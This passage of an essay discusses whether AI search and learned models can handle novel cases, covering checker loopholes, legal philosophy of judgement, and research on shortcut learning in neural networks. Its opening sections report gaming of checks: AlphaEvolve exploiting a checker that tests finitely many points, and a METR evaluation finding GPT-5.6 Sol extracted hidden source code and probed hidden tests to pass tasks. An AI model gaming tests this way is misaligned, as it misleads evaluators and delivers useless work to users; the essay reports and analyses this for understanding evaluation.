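Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a checker can only test it at a finite number of points. If the checker tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. Mathematicians can spot this fault and repair the checker, but only if they look at more than the score.

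### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Such loopholes can have a large effect, as an evaluation of an OpenAI model shows. The nonprofit research group METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

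| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | estimate is beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the highest estimate to nearly seven working weeks. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The low estimate may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR also says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

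Many of the answers that passed the tests on long tasks would have been useless to a user. METR discovered this by examining how the model had obtained them.

### Proofs and running code

Defenders of decision-time search reply that some checkers have almost no flaws to exploit. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. An error can get through only if the program has a bug or the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. In terms of the earlier formula, f is close to zero, so nearly everything the checker accepts is right even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. The 48-multiplication method can be checked in a similar way, since expanding its formulas and comparing them with the ordinary definition of matrix multiplication shows that it works for every pair of matrices. The score then measures exactly what people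 want, so Goodhart's law does not apply.

Such checks are not always available, even in mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve find a construction, a second AI system prove that it worked, and a third translate the proof into Lean. This succeeded for one construction in three dimensions, but in four dimensions the proof was too difficult for the third system, and the researchers had to check it by hand.

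Running code is usually a weaker check than proof, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of a language model's code by 32%, the checker compared the new code's outputs with the old code's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks also had automatic tests, so a checker must be accurate and the candidate must be unable to tamper with it.

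An imperfect checker can still be useful if people later measure the real result. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. The checker was a simulator based on past workloads. Engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect once it was in use. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise have gone unused.

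### Decisions without a strict check

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic checker, and that computers can simulate or automate only some experiments in the natural sciences. A laboratory can test whether a drug kills a bacterium, but if each test takes a week, running 300 tests one at a time takes almost six years.

For many decisions about people, the only automatic checker available is another learned model. A hospital could generate hundreds of treatment plans for a patient with an unfamiliar disease and score them with a network trained on earlier patients, but the disease would be just as new to that network. The search would favour plans that the network scores too highly, and comparing more plans would make it more likely to find one with a score that is far too high. Decision-time search helps with a new case only if the checker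 is still reliable there, which is much harder to guarantee for medicine than for multiplication.

Waiting for the outcome does not always show which option was best. A doctor sees how a patient does on the chosen treatment but not how the same patient would have done on another. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In other decisions, such as dividing a scarce medicine among patients, people may disagree about what the score should measure.

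## The view that judging a new case is not a search for an optimum

Some philosophers and legal theorists think that in many new cases, most of the work of judging comes before there is anything to optimise. For example, a better search cannot settle a disagreement about how to share out a scarce medicine.

### What a lowest-cost decision takes for granted

The standard method for choosing under uncertainty starts with a list of possible actions and a list of possible states of the world. Each state s has a probability p(s), each pair of action and state has a cost, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost:

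expected cost of a = sum over all states s of p(s) × cost(a, s)

The actions, the states and the costs all have to come from somewhere else. A supermarket till looking at an apple might use this table, with invented costs for the trouble each outcome causes:

| Action | It is an apple (98%) | It is a pear (2%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for an apple | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Charge for a pear | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
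| Call an assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The till charges for an apple, which is the right choice given the table. But the apple may be a half-eaten one that the customer brought from home, and the table has no column for that. If it had one, with a loss of 50 for charging her for her own food and still 2 for calling an assistant, calling the assistant would be best once the probability of that state passed about 3.6%. Bite marks would presumably raise the probability far above that.

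The table also has no row for "charge nothing", which is the right action but one the till cannot take. Even the cost of 50 is open to dispute, because a shop that counted only its takings would record the charge as a gain.

Anyone can add the column, the row and the costs afterwards, and the formula then gives a sensible answer. The argument is that somebody had to see that ownership mattered before the formula could help. An engineer could include a column for "something else", but would find it hard to fill in the costs without knowing what that something is, except for cautious actions such as calling for help. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave this kind of table its standard mathematical form, recognised the difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He called it ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, and limited the method to what he called small worlds.

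### Equity and open texture

Aristotle described a similar problem with laws in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A legislator has to write in general terms even about matters where no general statement is correct, so he writes what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Equity corrects the law in those cases. The judge should decide each one as the legislator would have, had he thought of it. Aristotle compares this to the lead rulers used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

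A law that holds in most cases resembles a decision rule with a low average loss, and Aristotle did not think the exceptions showed that the law was badly written. His test is to ask what the lawgiver would have said about the case. This works well for the half-eaten apple, because the supermarket's engineers would obviously have made an exception if they had thought of it. It works less well if the lawgiver would have had no settled opinion.

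The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed such cases in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Doubtful cases do not come labelled as vehicles or non-vehicles, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

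In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture and gave two reasons for it. Rule-makers don't know all the facts that will arise, and their aims are partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than drivers' convenience, but they had never considered whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in driving electric toy cars. In the table, both the column and the costs are missing, and asking what the rule-makers wanted may not supply them. Adding rules of interpretation doesn't solve the problem, because those rules also use general words. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, explains that Hart also saw an advantage in open texture, because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

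Hart also describes how a judge can go wrong in the penumbra. The judge thinks of an ordinary car, notes that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats these features as the definition of a vehicle. The judge then bans an electric toy car and permits bicycles, whatever the purpose of the rule. A network trained only on clear cases could easily make the same mistake, since these features would fit all its examples.

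But Hart doubted that judges often decide so blindly. He referred to a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover an aeroplane. He suggested that judges who seem to decide mechanically may be choosing the usual meaning deliberately, because they believe criminal laws should mean what an ordinary person would take them to mean.

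Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought Hart had made even the clear cases look too easy. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, and an image classifier could correctly label it as one, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Like the half-eaten apple, the truck looks familiar, but the purpose for which someone brought it makes it new.

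### Reckoning, judgement and theory

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith applies a related distinction to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present systems do "reckoning", meaning calculation and the processing of representations, and says they can far exceed people at it. He thinks judgement also requires a commitment to getting the world itself right and ethical responsibility for what one does. A person with judgement checks a description against the situation and abandons it if it doesn't fit. The till does not check whether "apple or pear" is a sensible way to divide up what is in front of it.

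Smith does not rule out machines having judgement, but his distinction between judgement and reckoning is hard to test because he defines judgement partly by what a system cares about. A machine might handle every new case well and still be reckoning by his definition.

In *Does algorithmic reckoning harm our ability for moral judgement?*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum worry that calculation is displacing judgement and that this could change morality itself, perhaps irreversibly. The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a similar criticism after the Pentagon Papers were leaked in 1971, writing that the officials who planned the Vietnam War had calculated instead of judging.

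Stader (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, disagrees with this way of putting it. He accepts that judgement and calculation are different, but concludes that this is why one cannot replace the other. In his account, the officials did use judgement when they wrongly decided that their calculations were an adequate picture of the war.

Stader uses Kant's distinction between determining judgement, which applies a given rule to a case, and reflecting judgement, which starts from a case and looks for a general idea that fits it. A football referee deciding whether a handball was intentional makes a determining judgement, and even this requires interpretation. Someone who encounters a half-eaten apple at a till for the first time needs reflecting judgement, because the rules for identifying fruit don't cover that case.

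People's judgements also go into building a system. A cook can follow a recipe that calls for a dash of salt, but the programmer of an automatic cake machine has to decide how much salt to add, when and where. With a neural network, people decide which data to collect and how to represent it. Stader argues that these decisions are then fixed and the calculation cannot revise them. He calls any use of the output prejudiced, meaning only that the user relies on judgements made earlier, as everyone often does. The important thing is whether users know what those judgements were.

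One of Stader's examples is Delphi, a network trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from online workers. On unseen examples, it gave the answer the developers counted as correct 92.8% of the time. When Stader asked whether he could kill "a tyrant", Delphi answered that it was wrong, but when he wrote "a Tyrant", it answered that it was okay. Delphi is several years old, so this mistake is weak evidence about current models, but Stader's main objection does not depend on it. The developers warned users not to treat Delphi's answers as advice, but they had assumed that the workers' answers about imaginary situations represented common sense. A high score could not test that assumption, because it only measured agreement with other answers from the same collection.

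Stader therefore asks developers to disclose the judgements and data behind a system, rather than every technical detail. Lindia (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Past*, replies that this may be impossible, since a system contains the prejudices of its dataset as well as those of its programmers. Stader's claim that algorithms can never replace judgement depends heavily on his definition of judgement as an act by a member of a community with a past and an open future. Like Smith's definition, this makes it hard for any result on new cases to count against the claim. His more practical point is that the supermarket's managers judged a fruit classifier good enough to charge customers unsupervised, and that the half-eaten apple shows a flaw in their judgement.

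In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg draw a different contrast, between AI's predictions, which they regard as based on past data, and people's ability to form a causal theory that the existing data seem to contradict. One of their main examples is powered flight. Before 1903, most recorded attempts had failed, and respected scientists doubted that a heavier-than-air machine would fly. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each, using their theory to decide what data to produce.

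Aristotle and Hart mostly ask what a rule is for, while Felin and Holweg are concerned with possibilities that are missing from the list because nobody has tried them. Their example also includes a good deal of optimisation. When the Wrights compared wing shapes in a wind tunnel, they were searching among candidates and had a reliable way to check each one. Many people who hold beliefs against the evidence are wrong, as inventors of perpetual motion machines have been, so a theory is useful only if someone can test it.

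### What a right result leaves out

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks nothing would be missing if a machine reached the same decisions as a good judge. As the philosopher John Tasioulas recounts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Volokh would accept a machine as a judge if expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, adds that algorithms give the same answer to identical cases. Human judges often decide such cases differently. In a study of randomly assigned US asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

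Tasioulas doubts that machines can yet match judges, but most of his argument would apply even if they could. He gives the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, which could be right nearly every time for the wrong reason. A court owes the losing side a legal justification, and that justification should be what produced the decision. A machine might write an excellent opinion that had no effect on its verdict. Tasioulas also thinks people have reason to want a judge who commits to a decision and can answer for it, even when they think the decision is wrong. The designers of an automated system can answer for adopting it, but he regards this as more remote than one person answering for one verdict.

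This argument is about what makes a decision good, so it could hold even if a machine got every novel case right. Tasioulas deliberately leaves equity out of it, although elsewhere in the chapter he calls equity "a demand of reason". He also allows that better results could sometimes outweigh the losses. Lucy (2023) is less accommodating in *Algorithms and adjudication*, arguing that the strongest enthusiasts for algorithmic judges misunderstand how courts decide hard cases and are in effect proposing to replace adjudication with something else.

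### Dworkin's right answers

Legal positivists such as Hart held that a judge makes new law in hard cases, where no existing rule clearly applies. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that there is nearly always a right answer to find. He often discussed *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that this principle was already part of the law.

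Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, looks for the set of principles that fits past decisions well enough and gives them the best moral justification, which sounds like a search for an optimum. Fitting past decisions resembles achieving a low loss on training examples, but several sets of principles may fit, and Hercules needs moral justification to choose among them. When several rules fit the training examples equally well, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and that bias has no necessary connection with what would justify the rule.

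If Dworkin is right, a hard case has an optimum, but his view gives no method for finding or recognising it. He accepted that no mechanical procedure can demonstrate the right answer and that reasonable lawyers will disagree about it. The only way to check the result of a search would therefore be to have another judge make the same contested moral assessment. His view is more useful to someone who thinks hard cases are a matter of taste than to an engineer who has to specify an objective function.

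### Uncertainty about the objective

Computer scientists have a more direct reply to the objection that someone must decide beforehand how bad each outcome would be. They say the system can be uncertain about this. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes machines that don't know exactly what people want and learn it from how people behave.

Suppose a till thinks there is a 90% chance that people care only about correct identification, in which case charging for the half-eaten apple is worth +1. There is a 10% chance that they also care about who owns the food, and then charging is worth −5. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If the till asks someone first, and that person stops it when charging would be wrong, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. So it should ask whenever asking costs less than 0.5. In general, writing U for the unknown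 value of an action and E for an average over the possibilities,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking a well-informed person is therefore never worse than deciding alone, apart from any loss from asking itself. This improves on a table of fixed losses and gives the machine a reason to accept correction.

However, the till had to include concern about ownership among the things people might want. If it gives that possibility a probability of zero, asking and going ahead both have a value of 1, so it goes ahead if asking has even a slight disadvantage. Evidence cannot correct this under the usual rule for updating probabilities, which multiplies the old probability, so zero stays zero. Designers can use a much broader set of possible objectives, but they still have to describe it somehow.

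In Hart's toy car example, the machine has no existing preference to learn if people have not yet decided how much quiet they would give up for the children. It can ask them to decide, but then the people are doing the judging. Tasioulas also objects that Russell's idea of intelligence covers skill in reaching goals but leaves out assessing them. A system that learned people's aims perfectly could still help them pursue bad ones.

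### Networks that have learned to discuss purposes

Language models have made the view harder to defend. Their training text contains many arguments about what rules are for, including judicial opinions and ordinary disputes about fairness. Given a written description of the half-eaten apple, a current model could well output that the customer already owns it and should be charged nothing. This would supply the missing column and the missing row, although no engineer had listed either.

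This reply also shows that the view is ambiguous, since it could be about how a model is trained or about how the trained model judges. Training the model was a search for a low loss, but the rule it produced need not work by searching for one. Optimisation might therefore produce a system that can judge new cases, even if judging is not itself a form of optimisation. The table shows that a fixed list can be incomplete, but not that a trained network can never extend it.

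Success on familiar examples would be weak evidence that a model can do this reliably. Textbooks have discussed vehicles in the park for decades, so a model may simply repeat what they say. A better test would use unpublished cases and leave the model to find the important fact, because whoever writes "the customer brought this apple from home" in a short description has already done much of the judging. Researchers have begun to compare language models with human judges on legal cases, but agreement with a verdict would not show whether the stated reasons produced it, which is Tasioulas's question.

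### Judgement as pattern recognition

Human judgement may itself be learned pattern recognition. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The commander did not know the fire was in the basement, but he had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire he thought he was fighting. Klein thinks years of experience had taught the commander what to expect, so he could tell when something didn't fit.

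If this is how judgement works, a network with enough experience might acquire it too. But Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted only where the environment is regular and people get enough practice with feedback. A genuinely novel case offers little of either. The commander had enough experience to know he should leave, but he didn't know where the fire was.

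So the reply narrows the supposed gap between people and networks without showing that either is reliable in new cases. It also means that the critics need evidence that human judges do better in such cases. The asylum figures are not encouraging, though they concern consistency in a familiar kind of case. Tasioulas acknowledges that human judges can be opaque and that their stated reasons may be rationalisations, but he answers that human judging at least makes real justification and responsibility possible. That may be a reason to prefer a human judge, but it doesn't show that she will decide unfamiliar cases correctly.

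## Does training select the intended rule?

Researchers can test some of the competing views directly by training a network on a task in which several rules fit the training data, then checking which rule it follows on new inputs. If the rule a network learns is a matter of chance, networks that differ only in random seed should follow different rules. If training favours simple rules, most of these networks should follow the shortest rule that fits the data, whether or not it is the intended one.

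### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". Every copy started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of a final layer that turned BERT's output into an answer.

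On held-out sentences like those in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 test items wrong.

The stress test targeted shortcuts, including the rule that a second sentence follows from a first if all its words appear in the first. That rule works for the example above but fails for the pairs below, in which the second sentence never follows from the first.

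| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so an average of 19% means that most copies were following the wrong rule rather than guessing. When the word-overlap rule gave the right answer, the copies were almost always right.

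Chance mattered, since one copy got every swapped pair wrong and another got two thirds of them right. But the copies also shared a bias towards word overlap. Even the best copy was only modestly better than guessing on swapped pairs, and all 100 failed on passive sentences. Training many copies and keeping the best one would have helped a lot on swapped pairs but almost nothing on passive sentences.

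McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different settings of the weights give an equally low loss, so small chance differences in training determine which one a network reaches. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training on sentences that cover more grammatical constructions. Current language models are far larger than BERT and were trained on far more text, so we can infer little about their grammar from these scores.

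### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Two equally good classifiers will usually get slightly different scores on a finite test by chance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured how much of the variation between training runs comes from this chance difference.

Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using different random seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test photographs in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so their seeds had mostly been lucky for the photographs in the first half.

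The size of this noise is easy to calculate if a network's mistakes on different photographs are independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get photograph i wrong, and n the number of photographs. Then

standard deviation of the test score = √(sum over i of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)) / n

For this network the formula gives 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so real differences between the runs account for roughly √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's exact estimate is 0.033. Retraining this network a thousand times and keeping the top scorer would therefore bring almost no gain on new photographs of the same kind.

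The 100 BERT copies, which scored nearly the same on familiar sentences, probably also differ little in their real accuracy on them. Jordan trained the same size of BERT 1,000 times on another sentence task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test scores but only about 0.21 in real accuracy. For a larger version of BERT, the standard deviation in real accuracy was much higher, at 2.08 points.

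But noise cannot explain the results on swapped sentences. If mistakes were independent, the standard deviation could be at most 50/√n points for a test of n sentences. The copies' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which would require a test of fewer than nine sentences, and the real test was far longer. The mistakes were not independent, because a copy that relies on word overlap gets nearly all such sentences wrong.

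Jordan found a milder version of the same contrast in images. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, 50 runs will usually include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' claim that networks which tie on the ordinary test can differ elsewhere, though Jordan says the cause of the extra variation is unknown.

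### When a list is shorter than the rule

The bias the BERT copies share needs a different explanation from the variation between them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a preference for simple rules can itself lead a network to learn the wrong one.

Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some 0s followed by an equal number of 1s, and its training data are all the strings of up to four characters. Of these 30 strings, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits every example. The intended rule has to check the order of the characters and compare two counts, which can take longer to describe than a list of two strings. A learner that picks the shortest rule would then choose the list and wrongly reject 000111.

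Longer training strings would correct this. Listing every acceptable string of up to 2n characters takes 2 + 4 + ... + 2n = n(n + 1) characters, which is 6 when n = 2, 110 when n = 10 and 10,100 when n = 100. The description of the intended rule stays the same length, so it eventually becomes shorter than the list. Broad data is supposed to favour the intended rule in this way, but it fails when a shortcut stays short however many examples there are, as "diagnose cancer if there is ink" does.

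### Hiding the rest of the calculation

Yang and colleagues tested their argument on calculations such as add(square(double(2)), 1) that keep only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two networks of the same design, each with about ten million weights, to write out the working and the answer.

The full-trace model reads everything written so far, like an ordinary reasoning model. The recursive model starts a new context for each subproblem, such as square(4), and copies only the answer back to the previous context. Both models learned from the same calculations.

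The full-trace model was capable of learning the intended rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a somewhat larger full-trace network can identify which text belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest, so it can compute everything the recursive model computes. The description-length bound on its in-distribution error is worse only by a constant factor. On new calculations of the familiar kind, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but both models eventually became almost perfect.

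They then trained both models on calculations with up to 595 tokens (words, digits or symbols) of working and tested them on longer ones.

| Length of working, as a multiple of 595 | Full-trace model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
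| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time. The full-trace model also did worse on calculations with more layers of subproblems than any in training, though its performance fell more gradually.

These figures do not prove that the full-trace model had learned a shortcut. Both networks learn a separate set of weights for each position in the text, and short training texts leave the weights for later positions untrained. That alone might make a full-trace model fail on long traces even if it had learned the right rule, while the recursive model rarely needs those positions.

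A second experiment by Yang and colleagues is more convincing. They made six training sets in which some pattern outside the current subproblem always matched the answer. In one, a value from deep inside the calculation equalled the final result. In another, the answer depended on whether it appeared at an even or an odd position in the working. They then removed the match between pattern and answer but kept the task's format the same. The full-trace model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and its answers matched the planted pattern in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model's accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 99.7%.

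The planted pattern and the intended rule worked equally well during training, but the full-trace model followed the pattern every time. That looks like a bias toward the easier rule rather than chance. However, the researchers chose patterns that are easy to learn, and the recursive model did not follow them only because it had no access to them.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a model with this kind of shortcut will fail on part of its own training data. Suppose the full-trace model has found a rule that is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then the model will get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when given that subproblem alone. If it got them all right, its rule would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the current subproblem, and it would have to be shorter than itself, which is impossible. Such a model might answer square(4)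 correctly in the middle of a long calculation and get it wrong as a separate question.

The recursive model has a guarantee that rules this out. If it handles a subproblem correctly in training, it will handle it correctly inside any larger calculation. The guarantee does not cover new subproblems, which account for part of the drop to 76.4%. Some very long calculations needed a page longer than 115 tokens, the maximum in training, and without them accuracy was 85.0%. In the supermarket example, the method helps with new combinations such as lemons in nets.

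Restricting a network's input requires the designer to know which information is irrelevant. The answer to square(4) never depends on the surrounding calculation, so hiding that calculation loses nothing. A till whose camera image was cropped to the fruit could not learn shortcuts from the lighting or the bags on the counter, but it also could not detect that the customer had taken the half-eaten apple out of her own handbag.

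### Using a shortcut without failing because of it

A classifier can follow a shortcut and still do well on new data. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out when this happens, using a model with only two yes-or-no signals. One signal has the same relation to the answer in every data source, while the other's relation varies between sources. In the skin-cancer example, the first signal could be a visible feature of the mole and the second could be the ink.

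The mole has correlation γ with the right answer, and the ink has correlation ρ. A signal with correlation r is right in (1 + r)/2 of cases, so a signal with correlation 0.8 is right 90% of the time and one with correlation −0.3 is right 35% of the time. The classifier adds the two signals with learned weights, and training includes a small penalty for large weights.

If the mole is always right, training still gives the ink some weight whenever it is helpful on average, but less than it gives the mole. The classifier follows the mole whenever the two disagree, so it makes no mistakes at any clinic. (Unlike in the opening two-feature example, the two signals here are the same size.)

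If the mole is sometimes misleading, training switches to the ink once ρ in the training data exceeds γ. From then on the classifier gives whatever answer the ink suggests. This does harm only at a clinic where ρ is lower than γ, and makes the classifier worse than guessing only where ρ is negative. Li's simulation uses γ = 0.55 and an average ρ of 0.80 in training, with two possible places to use the result:

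| Where | ρ | Errors if it follows the ink | Errors if it follows the mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| First new clinic | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Second new clinic | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The trained classifier is better than the intended one at the first clinic but dangerous at the second. More examples from the training hospitals would not help. Li gives a lower bound on the probability that a learner choosing between the two rules picks the shortcut. With these values, the bound exceeds 99% after 600 examples.

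A hospital that finds that its model uses ink cannot conclude that the model will fail at a particular clinic, and a good result at one new clinic does not prove that the model ignores ink. The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to a working classifier, because real images contain many overlapping signals and Li's simulations only confirm the formulas.

### Predicting the rule from a model's internals

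In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside 270 small transformers for signs that would predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar cases. The models had to accept or reject strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training examples. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

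All the models reached at least 99% on familiar strings. On the withheld kind, most followed something close to either the counting rule or the nesting rule. Both the random seed and the model's design affected which rule it learned. One-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer models. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made nesting more common in two-layer models and counting more common in the others.

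A third, smaller group accepted any withheld string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would get half of the invalid familiar strings wrong, yet these models got almost none wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, a network may apply to new cases a rule that it no longer appears to use on familiar ones.

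The researchers based their predictions on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each symbol contributes to the output. Some models had a head that separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models that showed this pattern on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the withheld ones. A similar sign helped predict the behaviour of 79 models that turned English statements into questions. That task requires moving the main verb's "does" to the front, rather than simply the first auxiliary verb in the statement.

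Li and colleagues tested whether these heads help the bracket models apply the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head got worse at nesting, as expected if the heads were helping. Models with the more common type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence indicated that a model had learned it. The change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so an engineer who tested it only on those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

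These results suggest that a model's behaviour on familiar data can provide evidence about its rule that its accuracy does not. But the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and could check the signs in hundreds of models, and they expect larger models to be harder to assess. Someone examining a medical classifier would have to suspect that it relies on the ink before they could look for signs of this.

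### Training for rules that hold across sources

Engineers can also try to change which rule training prefers. Shortcuts often vary between sources, as ink does between clinics, and in 2019 Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed a way to exploit this, called invariant risk minimisation. It looks for features that support the same best prediction at every source. The practical version minimises the average, over all training sources e, of

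costₑ + λ × (slopeₑ)²

Here slopeₑ is how fast the loss at source e would change if every output of the network were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. The engineer chooses λ, which sets how heavily these slopes count.

Suppose the ink's correlation with the right answer is 0.9 at one training hospital and 0.7 at the other, while the mole's is 0.55 at both. Every signal and answer is coded as +1 or −1. The best prediction from ink alone is 0.8 times the ink signal, with an average squared error of 0.36. The best prediction from the mole alone is 0.55 times its signal, with an average squared error of about 0.70. Plain training minimises this average error, so it favours the ink.

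The slopes for the ink rule are −0.16 at the first hospital and +0.16 at the second, because a larger multiplier would suit the first and a smaller one the second. The slopes average to zero, which is why plain training stops there, but their squares average 0.0256. With λ = 100, the total for the ink rule is therefore 0.36 + 100 × 0.0256 = 2.92. Scaling down its outputs lowers this only to about 1. The mole rule has a slope of zero at both hospitals, so its total is still 0.70, lower than the ink rule's total even after scaling.

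If the ink's correlation were 0.8 at both hospitals, its slopes would also be zero and the method would select it. The method therefore needs sources in which the shortcut differs, and someone has to record which source each example came from.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it and several alternatives with plain training on the pooled examples. They used seven image collections, each with several sources, and gave every method the same amount of tuning. Plain training did about as well as any of the others. Part of the difficulty is choosing a value such as λ, because an engineer who picks the value that scores best on the new source has used information that is supposed to be unavailable until the model is in use.

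Looking for invariant rules may still be worthwhile, because Li's two-signal model suggests that a benchmark could rank a successful method below plain training. At the first new clinic, where ink is still more reliable than the mole, a method that correctly learned to ignore ink would have an error rate 7.5 points higher than plain training. A benchmark made of such clinics would therefore rank it lower. It is not known whether this happened in the seven collections. The methods may instead have failed to ignore the shortcuts, since Li cites several papers which found that training methods designed for invariance can still learn them.

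The recursive model instead achieves invariance through its design, which hides everything outside the current subproblem. There is no λ to tune and no need for sources in which the shortcut varies. Many current language-model systems already give subtasks a separate context, which also saves computation. But Yang and colleagues' networks were small and learned from isolated subproblems from the start, so their experiment doesn't show that dividing up a task would remove a shortcut that a large model had already learned from complete texts.

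## Do the newest systems solve new problems?

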